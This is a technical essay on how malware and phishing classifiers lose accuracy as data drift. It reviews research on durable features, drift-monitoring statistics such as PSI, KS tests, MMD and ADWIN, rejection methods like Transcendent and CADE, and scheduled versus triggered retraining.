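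Joyce and colleagues tested this more directly, with 2,709 files from 75 malware families that were missing from their training data. The area under the precision-recall curve, a summary of precision at every level of recall, was 0.899 for these files, compared with about 0.997 for the full test set. They conclude that the detector copes with new versions of known families but is worse at new families. This is probably right, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. Malware made up half of the full test set, while the new families made up only 0.9% of the set used to test them, and this smaller share alone lowers precision.

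Evidence about changes within malware families is mixed. Only ten families appeared in every year of Haque and colleagues' data up to 2024. The features of six stayed fairly stable, while those of three others changed a lot, especially around 2017 and 2018. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* cites a 2012 study that found no significant drift within families, but that study covered few families and only features visible without running the programs.

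Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, came closer to isolating this cause. They trained models to tell one malware family from another, using the five largest families in KronoDroid, a collection of dated Android malware. They kept one family's samples fixed while moving the other's forward in time, so any loss of accuracy came from change within a single family. Models retrained on each new batch of 50 samples were much more accurate than a model trained only on the first batch, which suggests that the families changed.

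However, the design favors the retrained models. Berruz Chungata and colleagues tuned each model's settings on the test samples from its own batch, so the retrained models were tuned to every batch they were scored on, while the old model was tuned only to the first. The dates are also doubtful, since some samples are dated 2005, about three years before the first Android phone went on sale. And because no model had to separate malware from legitimate apps, the experiment can't show how much malware a detector would have missed.

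Whether malware counts as a new family or a changed version of an old one also depends partly on naming. Researchers take family names from antivirus products, so a heavily rewritten program counts as a new family if a vendor gives it a new name.

Legitimate software seems to contribute much less to the loss of accuracy, at least on Android. LightGBM wrongly flagged a smaller share of legitimate apps in later years than at the start, and Kan and colleagues saw no clear decline in Drebin's results on legitimate apps except in one month. The rule-based study also describes work by Chow and colleagues, who traced errors to particular groups of apps by comparing an old detector with others trained on parts of the future test data. They found that legitimate apps had very little effect.

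Changes in labels account for some of the apparent decay. Haque and colleagues labelled an app malicious if at least four antivirus products flagged it, and benign if none did. When they rechecked the malicious apps, under 1% of the total now counted as benign, but among those from 2017 the figure was 5.2%, and nearly half of that year's malicious apps were flagged by fewer products than before. Performance also fell sharply in 2017, so unreliable labels may have contributed. But even if the detector had correctly classified every relabelled app as benign, that would explain only about five percentage points of the missed-malware rate.

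They also repeated the test separately for malware that exactly 4 products had flagged, then exactly 5, and so on up to 13. LightGBM's F1 fell sharply in every case. Across the three test periods, it went from 85% to 24% to 13% with 4 products, and from 84% to 21% to 23% with 13. Disputed labels therefore can't be the main cause.

The threshold can still change how bad the decay looks. *REPLICANT* normally counted an app as malware if two products flagged it. Raising this to four cut the misclassification rate for 2022 malware from 63.8% to 46.9%, because the remaining malware was more obvious. Researchers also commonly discard apps that only a few products flag, so their tests leave out some of the hardest cases, which an operator would still have to classify.

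### How far the Android results carry over

The Android figures are good evidence that a detector can lose most of its value within a few years if it isn't updated, but they don't reliably show how fast any other classifier will decline. Kan and colleagues found less pronounced drift in Windows programs and PDF files, and results differ even among the Android collections.

The causes may differ too. Legitimate Android apps contributed little to the loss of accuracy, but legitimate email can change overnight when a filter gains a new customer, as happened when Abnormal Security took on a church. Michel and colleagues also note that new kinds of legitimate traffic keep appearing throughout a network's life. In these settings an old classifier may raise more false alarms as well as miss more attacks, so counting only missed attacks could understate its loss of accuracy.

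The rules for testing classifiers generalize better across studies than the accuracy figures do. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, examined intrusion detection studies that rank the same kinds of algorithm in different orders. In one, random forests reached 99.9% accuracy and neural networks 98%, while in others neural networks ranked first. Le attributes the disagreement to differences in study design, which can change a result by more than the margin between the algorithms. A two-point lead in a shuffled test is therefore a weak reason to choose one detector over another.

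An operator can measure decay directly from stored data. For the example filter, engineers would train on January's mail and test on each later month without retraining, keeping phishing at its usual 1%. They also need the feature values that were available when each message arrived. If they look up January's links in today's reputation database, the results will include attacks that nobody had reported in January, so the test will use information the filter didn't have at the time. To make the test possible later, the filter has to save these values as mail arrives.

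## Choosing features that stay informative

Some features keep the meaning they had in training because their values update as the people or programs they describe change. Engineers who choose these features have less to fix by retraining.

### Identities and running summaries

The example filter could give each sender address its own feature and learn a weight for it. That weight reflects how the sender behaved during the training period and stays the same until somebody retrains the model. Alternatively, the filter could count the messages the sender has sent to this recipient in the last 30 days. The count changes with every message, but the learned rule that many past messages mean low risk can stay the same.

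In SuperDataScience's 2023 interview, Shiebler gave the example of one customer with a 10-person customer service team and a new customer with a team of 500. Memorizing the 10 agents doesn't help a model with the 500. He advised describing people by statistics such as how often they receive mail from outside the company.

Suppose every employee gets one phishing message from a stranger every ten days. An ordinary employee gets two messages a day from strangers, so 5% of them are phishing. A customer service agent gets 40, so only 0.25% are. A model that treats the new customer's 500 agents as ordinary employees overestimates the risk of their 20,000 daily messages from strangers twentyfold. If the model's features include n, the number of messages a person gets from strangers each day, it can learn from the first customer that the risk is about 0.1/n, and the same formula works for the second.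 Including n turns what would be a concept shift for a model that memorized people into a covariate shift. The formula fails if attackers send the new agents more phishing than they sent the old ones.

The length of the counting period also matters. Three days after an ordinary employee moves to customer service, their 30-day average is still only 5.8 messages from strangers a day, while their 7-day average has reached 18. A shorter period adapts faster but is easier for an attacker to fill with harmless messages.

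Abnormal Security retrained its main models weekly, mostly to keep up with changes among its customers. Shiebler said attackers change faster than that, so the company relied on running summaries to react to them.

### What it costs an attacker to change a feature

A feature also lasts longer if attackers have to spend a lot to change it. The costs in this table are rough judgments.

| Feature | How an attacker changes it | Cost |
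|---|---|---|
| File hash (a fingerprint computed from a file's contents) | Alter one byte | Almost nothing |
| Domain | Register another one | A few dollars |
| Wording | Have a language model rewrite the message | Almost nothing |
| Program behavior | Find another way to do the same harm | Skilled programming |
| History with the target | Take over an account the target deals with, or build up a history | Money or weeks of work |

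Shiebler said that better tools had made it much easier for attackers to change domains and other known signs of an attack, and that generative AI could now tailor a message to its recipient automatically. He thought the defender's greatest advantage was knowing the target, since an attacker usually can't see who wrote to that person yesterday. An attacker can buy access to a mailbox in a large supplier's billing department, but this is expensive, and the supplier's security team will probably cut it off soon.

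Features that are easy for attackers to change are still useful, because attackers often reuse them. A bad domain identifies other messages in the same campaign, even if it doesn't help detect the next campaign. In Bigeye's interview *Dan Shiebler, Abnormal*, Shiebler described running many separate detectors, some of which use only signals that attackers can't control. The system acts on a message if any detector is confident enough. This makes the system harder to evade, but false alarms add up. Ten detectors that each wrongly flag a different 0.1% of legitimate mail would together flag 1%.

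### Tests of history-based features

Shiebler's account is weak evidence of how well these ideas work, because Abnormal sells a product built on them and he gave no error rates for it. Academic researchers have tested similar features.

In *Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings*, Ho, Sharma and colleagues (2017) tested a detector on almost four years of records from a US national laboratory, including 370 million emails. The records showed, for example, how often employees had visited a website before and which cities they had logged in from. The detector caught six of the seven known attacks that had succeeded, nine that had failed, and two that nobody had noticed. It raised fewer than ten alerts a day, and an analyst could check a month's worth in about 15 minutes. Standard methods using the same features needed at least nine times as many alerts to find the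 same attacks. This is a very good result, but it comes from one organization and a handful of attacks, and it doesn't show how much the history contributed and how much the scoring method did.

In *Reading Between The Lines*, Gascon, Ullrich and colleagues (2018) came closer to testing whether attackers can imitate a history they can't see. They built a profile of each sender from the recipient's mailbox, using details such as the order of the headers, how the email program encodes attachments, and the servers a message passes through. On more than 700,000 emails, the profiles exposed 90% of messages with a forged sender address and wrongly flagged fewer than one legitimate message in 10,000. Forgeries got through reliably only when the simulated attacker had complete emails from the real sender, as delivered to the recipient. A digital signature can also expose a forged address, but fewer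 than 5% of these emails had one.

### Grouping equivalent programming calls

Malware detectors can use a different kind of lasting feature. Android apps work by calling functions that the operating system provides, and many detectors have a separate feature for each call. This is a weakness when malware is updated, as the spyware XLoader was. One version read the phone's device ID and sent it over an ordinary web connection. A later version collected three more identifiers and sent everything over an encrypted socket, another kind of network connection. In simplified form, the two versions use six different calls in total and share only one, although both steal identifiers and send them out.

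Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing State-of-the-art Classifiers with API Semantics to Detect Evolved Android Malware*, built a system called APIGraph that groups calls with similar purposes. It reads Android's official documentation and builds a graph of calls, classes, packages and permissions, with links such as "requires this permission" or "replaced by this call". It then gives every item and every type of link a vector (a list of numbers) and adjusts the vectors to minimize

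‖h + r − t‖²

over all links, where h is the item at the start of a link, r the type of link, and t the item at the end. Two calls that need the same permission have the same r and t, so training pulls both of their vectors towards t − r, and therefore towards each other. Finally, APIGraph sorts the calls into 2,000 groups by the distance between their vectors, and the detector uses groups as features instead of single calls.

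This also helps when Android changes. For example, the documentation for the call that reads the device ID marks that call as deprecated and lists its replacements. APIGraph can therefore link the old call to its replacements before any malware uses them.

Zhang and colleagues trained four detectors on one year's apps and tested them on the next year's, with test years from 2013 to 2018. The table gives the average area under time for F1. The last column comes from a separate test, in which they retrained a detector whenever its F1 fell below 80%, adding labeled apps until it reached 90%.

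| Detector | Original features | Grouped calls | Reduction in labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MamaDroid | 62.7% | 74.8% | 33% |
| DroidEvolver | 73.4% | 87.7% | 38% |
| Drebin | 75.0% | 86.7% | 96% |
| Drebin with a neural network | 79.9% | 86.8% | 67% |

MamaDroid's original version already grouped calls by software package, so its gain suggests that grouping by meaning helps beyond just reducing the number of features. The 96% saving in labels for Drebin probably depends a lot on the chosen thresholds, since a detector that stays just below 90% keeps needing new labels.

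Zhang and colleagues also found that successive samples from the same malware family had nearly identical sets of groups, while their sets of single calls overlapped much less. This is weaker evidence, because grouping calls at random would also increase the overlap. The researchers counted an app as malware only if at least 15 antivirus products flagged it, so this test too leaves out hard cases. They also excluded malware that hides its calls from analysis.

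*Slowing Down the Aging of Learning-based Malware Detectors with API Knowledge* (2022) extends APIGraph from Android to Windows detectors, and *Mitigating the Impact of Malware Evolution on API Sequence-based Windows Malware Detector* (2024) builds a similar graph from Windows documentation. The 2024 paper gives the example of RegOpenKeyEx and RegOpenKeyTransacted, two calls that do the same job with nearly the same inputs.

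### Adding behavior to malware detection

Malware authors can change how a file looks by adding dummy code, but finding a new way to survive a restart or hide stolen data takes more work. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines a standard detector, which uses boosted trees on static features, with reports of what each program did in a sandbox. It uses the BODMAS collection of Windows files, with training data up to September 2019 and test data from the following 12 months.

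A large language model, Gemini 3 Pro, read the reports on 4,307 malicious files and wrote about 14,000 detection rules. Saul and colleagues discarded every rule that flagged any of 7,006 harmless files or failed other checks. The rules needed this checking because the language model on its own caught 96% of malware but wrongly flagged 8.8% of harmless files. Saul and colleagues then grouped the remaining 8,648 rules by similar name. A file that matches no rule counts as harmless, and one that matches more than six groups counts as malicious. The language model classifies the files in between. Trident takes a majority vote of the boosted trees, the rules and the language model.

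| Average over the test months | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, static features | 93.6% | 0.10% |
| The same, retrained monthly | 95.8% | 0.08% |
| Behavior rules and language model | 93.6% | 0.24% |
| Trident | 96.4% | 0.03% |

The averages don't show how much the boosted trees aged. Over the year, their F1 fell from 97.5% to 91%, while Trident's stayed at 97.5%. Changes within known families hurt the boosted trees more than new families did. In the last month, they missed 15% of malware from families they had trained on, up from 4% at the start, and these made up about three quarters of their misses that month. They missed 27% of malware from new families, compared with 17% for the rules and language model, but new families made up only 15% of that month's malware.

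Three ordinary models trained on the same sandbox reports as Trident lost accuracy, so behavioral features alone don't explain Trident's stability. Saul and colleagues suggest that the language model's general knowledge keeps it from learning accidental patterns. In one earlier collection of sandbox reports, the word "Spotify" appeared only in malware. An ordinary model would treat the word as a sign of malware, but a language model can identify it as the name of a music service.

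That knowledge also raises the possibility that Gemini had seen these old files in its training data. To check, Saul and colleagues repeated the rule-writing with malware from 2026. The rules caught 93.9% of 589 test files, about the same as before, so memorization is an unlikely explanation. But the new test had no recent harmless files, and its training and test malware came from the same year, so it provides little evidence about false alarms or aging today.

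Trident also needs a sandbox report for every file, which can take five minutes or more to produce. Some malware detects the sandbox and does nothing, and some crashes. Malware that the rules missed had much shorter reports, and static features are most useful for those files.

### Where histories fail

Running summaries are of little use for senders with no history. In the national laboratory's mail, about 40% of sender names appeared only once. Flagging every new name that never became a regular correspondent would have produced 1.1 million alerts. Established senders change too. Of the names with more than 100 emails, 52% used more than one address.

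A common remedy is to start from a group average and let the person's own record gradually replace it. If s of a person's n messages came from strangers and the average share is m, the filter can estimate that person's share as

(s + km) / (n + k),

where k sets how much evidence it takes to outweigh the average. With m = 5% and k = 20, a new customer service agent who has received nine messages from strangers out of ten gets an estimate of 33%. After 180 out of 200, it is 82%. Using the average for the agent's team instead of the whole company would give a better start.

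Summaries also tend to share a data store. Shiebler warned in a 2022 post on his website that if such a store fails under heavy load, most models that depend on it will fail too. If the software then reports every count as zero, long-standing correspondents will all appear to be new contacts. Feature-dropout training should therefore remove all the summaries from one store together.

A patient attacker can create a history with a recipient by sending harmless messages for a few weeks. The number of times the recipient has written to the sender is a better feature, because the attacker then has to get replies. That takes more effort for each target, though language models are making it easier to hold a conversation.

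An attacker who takes over a trusted account inherits its history and can read the mailbox to learn what normal messages look like. In *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale*, Ho, Cidon and colleagues (2019) worked with the security company Barracuda to study phishing sent from hijacked accounts, using 113 million emails from 92 organizations. Among the organizations chosen at random, about 14% had at least one such attack within seven months. At least 11% of the hijacked accounts led to the takeover of another. More than 80% of the attacks came during the account owner's normal working hours, so a history of when people send mail would have exposed few of them.

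Other histories still helped. The detector in this study compared each message's recipients with those on employees' emails from the previous month, because a hijacked account often writes to people who don't normally appear together. This feature had 17% of the model's total weight. A history of which websites employees usually link to had only 1%, probably because a general ranking of website popularity already provided the same information. In the test months, the detector caught 87% of known attacks with fewer than four false alarms per million emails. The true detection rate is probably lower, since nobody knows how many attacks went unreported.

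The number of recipients had a weight of 34%, twice that of the comparison of recipient lists. An attacker can easily write to fewer people, but would then capture fewer accounts. Nearly all the hijacked accounts in the training data wrote to at least 25 people, and on average it took 542 employee recipients to capture one new account. At that rate, an attacker who stayed below 25 recipients per account would need more than 20 hijacked accounts to gain one more. Carefully targeted messages would probably succeed more often, so a skilled attacker may need far fewer accounts.

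## Monitoring for drift

Even well-chosen features become somewhat less useful over time, and the labels needed to measure a classifier's current error rate arrive late, so an operator has to rely on other signs of trouble in the meantime. In a mail filter, software can count missing values within a minute. Comparing current features and scores with those from an earlier period requires mail collected over hours or a day, and finding out which messages the filter got wrong can take weeks.

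### Missing and default values

The example filter receives about 700 messages a minute. If the domain lookup normally fails for 0.5% of them, there are three or four failures a minute. A full outage raises that to about 700, and a partial outage in which one lookup in five fails raises it to about 140. Either increase is obvious almost immediately.

The count works only if the software records a failed lookup as missing. If it fills in a zero instead, the operator has to track how often each feature takes its default value. In the earlier example, 0.5% of mail came from domains registered that day and so had a domain age of zero. When one lookup in five fails, the share of mail with a recorded domain age of zero rises to about 20%.

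Stale data leave no gaps, so it also helps to monitor how long ago each source last changed. A link database that normally updates every few minutes and hasn't done so since yesterday has almost certainly failed. None of these checks will reveal an attacker who uses a hijacked old domain.

### Comparing feature distributions

The population stability index (PSI), a common tool in credit scoring, measures how far a feature's values have moved. Engineers divide the values into bins. If e is the share of items in a bin during a reference period and a is the share now, then

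PSI = Σ (a − e) · ln(a / e),

summed over the bins. *Metric Hub* (2026) describes it as a symmetric version of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

Suppose 50% of mail comes from domains more than ten years old, 30% from domains between one and ten years old, and 20% from younger ones. A month later the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. The three bins contribute 0.022, 0 and 0.041 to the population stability index (PSI), which is therefore about 0.06. By the rule of thumb in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. This shift would therefore not raise an alarm, even though the share of mail from the youngest domains has grown by half.

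A rise in phishing is much harder to detect. Suppose an ideal feature puts all phishing in one bin and all legitimate mail in another. If phishing doubles from 1% to 2% of mail, the bins contribute 0.0069 and 0.0001 to the population stability index (PSI). The total is 0.007, less than a tenth of the customary alarm level of 0.1. Phishing would have to reach about 6.3% of mail to set off the alarm. Real features separate the classes less well, so their PSI would rise even less.

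The customary levels also do not depend on the amount of data. The 2023 review describes work by du Pisanie and Visagie, who showed that a sensible threshold falls as the sample grows and rises with the number of bins. With ten equal bins and only 100 new messages, PSI averages about 0.09 by chance alone and exceeds 0.1 roughly a third of the time. With a million messages, the average due to chance is about 0.00001, so a PSI of 0.007 would be overwhelming evidence of a change.

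The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic needs no bins. It is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions,

D = max |F(x) − G(x)|,

where F(x) is the share of reference items with a value of at most x, and G(x) is the same share now. In the example of domain ages, D is 0.10. For two samples of n items each, chance makes D larger than 1.36 · √(2/n) about one time in twenty. That limit is 0.061 for 1,000 messages and 0.0019 for a million. A KS test on a full day's mail would therefore detect the doubling of phishing through the ideal feature, where D is 0.01. It would also raise an alarm when a public holiday changed the mix of mail by a fifth of a percentage point.

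Engineers normally apply both measures to one feature at a time. Suppose 10% of messages come from new senders, 10% ask for a payment, and 1% do both. If the share that do both rises to 5% while the two separate shares stay at 10%, testing each feature separately will not detect the change. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025) point out this limitation of feature-by-feature KS tests in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*.

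Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such changes because it compares messages on all their features together. It scores the similarity of pairs of messages, then compares the average score within each batch with the average between the two batches. If today's messages resemble each other more than they resemble last month's, the mail has changed. To see whether chance could explain the difference, the software shuffles the messages between the batches many times and repeats the calculation. Two batches of 10,000 messages form about 200 million pairs, so an operator would normally run MMD on samples. A sample of 10,000 contains only about 100 phishing messages.

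### False alarms from hundreds of features

A filter that runs a Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test on each of its 300 features every day, at a significance level of 1%, will average three false alarms a day even if nothing has changed. If the tests are independent, about 95% of days will have at least one false alarm. Dividing the significance level by 300 reduces this to about one day in a hundred, but each feature's distribution then has to shift about 1.4 times as far to raise an alarm.

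This correction does not filter out changes that are real but harmless. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared the two halves of a fraud-detection dataset of 590,000 card and online payments. KS tests found that 190 of 428 features had shifted at a significance level of 0.1%, where fewer than one would be expected by chance. Yet the shift did not consistently make the fraud model worse, so investigating all 190 alarms would probably have wasted an engineer's time.

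The choice of features to test can matter as much as the choice of test. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) reports that one KS-based detector found no drift in a data set from Alibaba, so a model that relied on it to trigger retraining was never retrained. On a data set from Google, two other KS-based detectors signaled drift constantly. It seems sensible to watch mainly the features that most influence the score, compare each day with the same weekday in earlier weeks, and ignore changes too small to affect many decisions.

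### Watching the scores

The filter's scores combine its features according to their importance, so a change in the scores is more likely to matter than a change in a single feature. On a normal day the example filter flags 18,900 messages. If phishing doubles and looks the same as before, it flags 27,800, a 47% rise that is easy to see on a chart. The PSI for flagged and unflagged mail would still be below 0.004, so a count is better here. Scores also jump when a new release of the text model behaves differently, or when a broken lookup makes every domain look new.

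A change at one customer can be too small to notice in the total number of flags. If the filter starts flagging 100 of a small company's 500 daily messages instead of 10, the total rises by less than half a percent. The church whose donation offers looked like scams would have stood out only if flags were counted separately for each customer.

The more serious weakness of monitoring scores is that successful evasion barely changes them. Suppose attackers send 15,000 phishing messages a day instead of 10,000, and recall falls from 90% to 60% because many of the new ones look legitimate. The filter still catches 9,000 and flags 18,850 messages in all, 50 fewer than usual. A daily chart of flagged messages would look flat, even though the number of missed attacks has risen from 1,000 to 6,000.

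Some systems monitor the internal values from which a neural network computes its score. In *Navigating the Latent Manifold*, Zha, Kang and colleagues (2026) group these values into clusters and check how many new items fall outside them. They designed the method for network intrusion detection and argue that monitoring has to work without labels, because anyone who analyzes enough traffic to label it will already have noticed the drift.

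### Finding individual items that look unfamiliar

A new attack may account for only a few dozen messages in a million, too few to change any average noticeably. Two well-known methods, Transcendent and CADE, instead check whether each item resembles the training data.

Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, built Transcendent on conformal prediction, a statistical method that judges a new item by comparing it with past ones. The system first needs a measure of how unusual an item is for a given class. For a linear classifier, this can be how close the item lies to the boundary between the classes. The p-value of a new item is then the share of past items in the class that are at least as unusual:

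p = (number of past items at least as unusual) / (number of past items).

Two numbers follow for each prediction:

- **Credibility** is the p-value for the class that the classifier predicted.
- **Confidence** is 1 minus the highest p-value for any other class.

Suppose the filter classifies a message as legitimate. Of 10,000 past legitimate messages, 200 are at least as unusual, so its credibility is 2%. Its p-value for phishing is 1%, so its confidence is 99%. The message fits neither class well, but it fits phishing even less. Another message has p-values of 40% for legitimate mail and 35% for phishing, so its credibility is 40% and its confidence is 65%. It could plausibly be either. An ordinary classifier's probabilities don't show this difference, because they have to add up to 100% even if the message resembles neither class.

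Transcendent rejects a prediction when its credibility is below a threshold set separately for each class. Barbero and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 on the remaining items while rejecting fewer than 15%. They trained the Android detector Drebin on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next four years. Without rejection, its area under time for F1 was 48%. The best version using credibility alone took a majority vote over ten calibration sets and reached 95% on the apps that Transcendent kept. Using the classifier's own probabilities instead of credibility gave 53%.

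These results are impressive, but they don't show how the rejected apps should be handled. In two of the three versions, F1 on the rejected apps was zero, which means only that the classifier would have caught none of the malware among them. Barbero and colleagues conclude that it would have got all the rejected apps wrong, but F1 doesn't count legitimate apps that the classifier would have passed correctly. Analysts still have to examine those apps.

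CADE, from Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *CADE*, learns its own measure of distance. A neural network compresses each item into a short list of numbers, and training adjusts the network to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · [(1 − y) · d² + y · max(0, m − d)²].

The first term is the network's error in rebuilding the item x from its compressed form. The second applies to a pair of items a distance d apart. Training pulls the pair together if both belong to the same class (y = 0), and pushes them apart until d reaches m if they belong to different classes (y = 1). λ sets the balance between the two terms.

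After training, each class forms a compact group with a center. CADE measures a new item's distance from each center and compares it with the typical distance for that class:

score = |distance − median distance| / MAD.

MAD measures spread, based on how far the distances in a class usually lie from their median. An item counts as unfamiliar if its score is above 3.5 for every class. Suppose legitimate mail has a median distance of 2 and a MAD of 0.5, while phishing has a median distance of 1 and a MAD of 0.2. A message at distance 5 from the center of legitimate mail and 3 from the center of phishing scores 6 for legitimate mail and 10 for phishing, so CADE would send it to an analyst.

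Yang and colleagues tested whether CADE could find malware families absent from the training data. They left out one of eight Android families at a time, and CADE's average F1 was 96%, compared with 80% for Transcend, the predecessor of Transcendent. These figures are for an analyst who works down CADE's ranking and stops at the best possible point, which nobody would know in practice. In a test on Windows malware from the security company Blue Hexagon, CADE was trained on 10 families and found 153 of 160 new ones. When it was trained on 15 families, its F1 fell from 95% to 87%, largely because some new variants of known families looked stranger than the new families.

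CADE also lists the features that set an item apart from the nearest known class, which gives an analyst a much better start than an alarm alone. For one Android sample, it picked out 42 of more than 1,000 features, many of them related to sending and reading text messages. This matched outside reports that the sample's family signs victims up for paid text services.

### How well item-by-item detection works on newer malware

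A later test gave much weaker results. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, used the same Android apps from 2021 to 2024 as *REPLICANT*. They retrained each detector every month with labels for 400 apps, then measured what share of a month's errors were among the 400 apps that each method ranked as most doubtful. Those 400 were about 12% of the month's apps on average, so choosing apps at random would have found about 12% of the errors.

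The best of 16 scoring methods found 31%. Four versions of Transcendent found between 25% and 27%, and CADE's distance score found 18%. Rejecting doubtful apps with Transcendent raised F1 on the remaining ones by six or seven points, but the best version reached only 45%. Unlike Barbero and colleagues, Herzog and colleagues set the thresholds without labels, to match a fixed workload. This is closer to what an operator could do, and it may explain part of the difference in results.

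The classifier got 16.8% of the 1% of apps that CADE found most familiar wrong, about twice its average error rate. This makes sense if malware succeeds by resembling legitimate apps. A phishing message that copies a real invoice and comes from a hijacked account will also look familiar, so a search for strange messages won't find it. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies attackers who deliberately try to make malware look familiar.

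### What rejected items cost

Someone or something must examine each rejected item. In Barbero and colleagues' test, Transcendent rejected about 26 apps a day, well below the 80 a day that they say an average company can label. If the example email filter rejected 15% of its mail, or 150,000 messages, and each took two minutes to check, the work would occupy 625 analysts for a full working day. To stay within a capacity of 80 a day, the filter would have to reject fewer than one message in 10,000.

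An email operator would therefore have to send most rejected messages to a slower automatic check, such as a sandbox, and leave only the strangest for people to review. Barbero and colleagues suggest a similar approach for fake accounts, where a doubtful case could trigger a simple test at the next login.

Analysts' workload is also hard to keep steady. Every month, Herzog and colleagues reset each method's threshold to the level that would have sent analysts 400 apps a month over the previous half year. Thirteen of the 16 methods then sent fewer apps than intended on average, while one sent about twice the intended number. A security team that staffs for the intended number could have idle analysts one year and a long queue the next.

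### Error rates and late labels

Once labels arrive, the operator can measure errors directly. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) describes several detectors that do this. DDM compares the current error rate with the lowest so far. Page-Hinkley adds up small deviations until their total passes a limit, which helps it detect slow changes.

ADWIN, probably the best known, keeps a window of recent results and tries splitting it into an older and a newer part. If their error rates differ by more than chance allows, it reports drift and drops the older part. In its simplest form, with n₀ and n₁ results in the two parts, n in total, and a false-alarm setting δ, the difference has to exceed

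√( ½ · (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) · ln(4n/δ) ).

With 1,000 results in each part and δ at 0.002, that is about 12 percentage points. If the filter's recall fell from 90% to 80%, ADWIN would stay silent. With 10,000 results in each part the limit is about 4 points. (Refined versions have somewhat lower limits when errors are rare.)

It is important to track recall and false positives separately, because a large fall in recall can have little effect on the overall error rate. The example filter makes 10,900 errors a day, of which 9,900 are false positives, so its overall error rate is 1.09%. If recall halves to 45%, the error rate rises only to 1.54%. Rare attacks can also cause a drift detector to raise false alarms. On Dasari's fraud data, where 3.5% of payments were fraudulent, ADWIN used all its allowed retrainings on these false alarms in 51 of 54 trial settings.

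The main obstacle is that labels arrive late. If a filter receives 10,000 phishing messages a day and its recall drops overnight from 90% to 60%, it misses 3,000 more of them each day. If reports take a week to arrive, it will have missed 21,000 more before an error-based detector has any labels from after the drop.

Late labels are also incomplete, which makes the filter's recall look higher than it is. Suppose 10,000 phishing messages arrive, analysts confirm all those in quarantine, and recipients report only one in five of those that get through. At a true recall of 90%, the records contain 9,000 caught and 200 missed, so measured recall is 98%. At a true recall of 60%, they contain 6,000 caught and 800 missed, so measured recall is 88%. A 30-point fall in true recall therefore appears as a 10-point fall, and during the first days, before any reports arrive, measured recall stays at 100%.

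Checking a random sample of delivered mail avoids this bias but takes a lot of work. In 1,000 delivered messages, an analyst would find about one phishing message at 90% recall and about four at 60%. These counts are too small to measure recall precisely, but finding about four a day for several days would suggest that recall has fallen sharply.

### Drift that detectors cannot see

A drift detector that compares the wrong periods can miss a change, however good its statistics are. Most detectors compare the items in a reference window with those in a current window. They use only the average content of each window, so they miss any change that leaves the two averages equal.

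Hinder and colleagues worked out which changes these are. Let P and Q be two kinds of mail, and let a share f(t) of the mail at time t be of kind P. The blind spot then depends on how the detector chooses its windows:

| Reference window | Changes it can't see |
|---|---|
| The period just before the current window, of equal length | Any pattern that repeats once per window length |
| A fixed initial period | A pattern that repeats once per current window, with the same average as the initial period |
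| Everything up to the current window | Changes within the initial period, if the mix afterwards stays constant at that period's average |

Suppose the example filter compares the last 24 hours with the 24 hours before. A campaign that runs from two to four every morning appears equally in both windows, whatever time the test runs. The mail changes drastically twice a night, but the two averages are identical, so a more sensitive statistic would not detect the change either.

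Hinder and colleagues ran detectors based on MMD over artificial streams of 1,000 items. When the pattern matched the window length of 100, a detector with two sliding windows usually produced a smallest p-value between 0.27 and 0.39 across the whole stream, far too high to raise an alarm. A detector with a fixed reference window of 150 items found the same change every time or almost every time. The results matched the theory in 24 of the 25 combinations.

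This suggests running two detectors with different window lengths, since a change would then go undetected only if both missed it. With sliding windows of 24 hours and 7 hours, both would miss only patterns that repeat every hour. According to Hinder and colleagues, a test that looks for any change within a single window avoids the problem altogether.

The blind spot can also be useful. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network, where demand changes between day and night and between weekdays and weekends. A detector with one-day windows raised alarms at weekends. It mainly detected the leak when the windows were one week long, because each window then contained the same mix of days. This advantage disappeared with windows of six and a half days. An email operator who gets unwanted alarms every Saturday could also use one-week windows, as long as some other check covers weekly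 patterns.

### Retraining on a schedule instead

Given these difficulties, an operator might skip drift detection and retrain every week or month. Dasari tested this in 3,933 simulated runs, some on artificial data and others on network traffic or loan records. Each model could be retrained at most 5, 10 or 20 times. The table shows accuracy after the data changed, for models that stayed fixed between retrainings.

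| | Fixed schedule | When errors pass a threshold | When ADWIN reports drift | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, sudden change | 70.3% | 61.8% | 61.4% | 48.9% |
| Artificial data, gradual change | 71.2% | 61.4% | 55.2% | 50.1% |
| Artificial data, recurring change | 56.0% | 60.1% | 57.8% | 52.5% |
| Network intrusions, average of all three | 84.4% | 75.8% | 71.2% | 28.7% |

Retraining on a schedule performed best except when the data kept switching back and forth, where its disadvantage could be due to chance. The error threshold used up most of its retrainings before the change happened. ADWIN used only 30% of its retrainings because a gradual change never produced a sharp enough contrast between the older and newer results.

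The comparison is somewhat unfair to the error threshold. On the artificial data, it triggered when the error rate over the last 200 items passed 27%, and the normal rate was about 24%. Chance alone moves the error rate of 200 items by about three points, so frequent false alarms were inevitable. But Dasari chose the setting by a careful procedure, and operators in a hurry may well do worse. The simulation also supplied every label immediately. Dasari expects late labels to hurt the error-based triggers further, although they would also hurt the schedule, which would have to retrain on older examples.

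Drift detectors don't have to rely on the classifier's errors. In a study of Android malware families, Berruz Chungata and colleagues triggered retraining from changes in the features alone. One of their detectors sorts the samples into clusters and reports drift when the clusters become noticeably more or less distinct. With a neural network, average accuracy was 82.5% without retraining, 96.7% with retraining on every batch of 50 samples, and 94.8% with retraining only when this detector reported drift. Using the detector avoided more than 58% of the retrainings.

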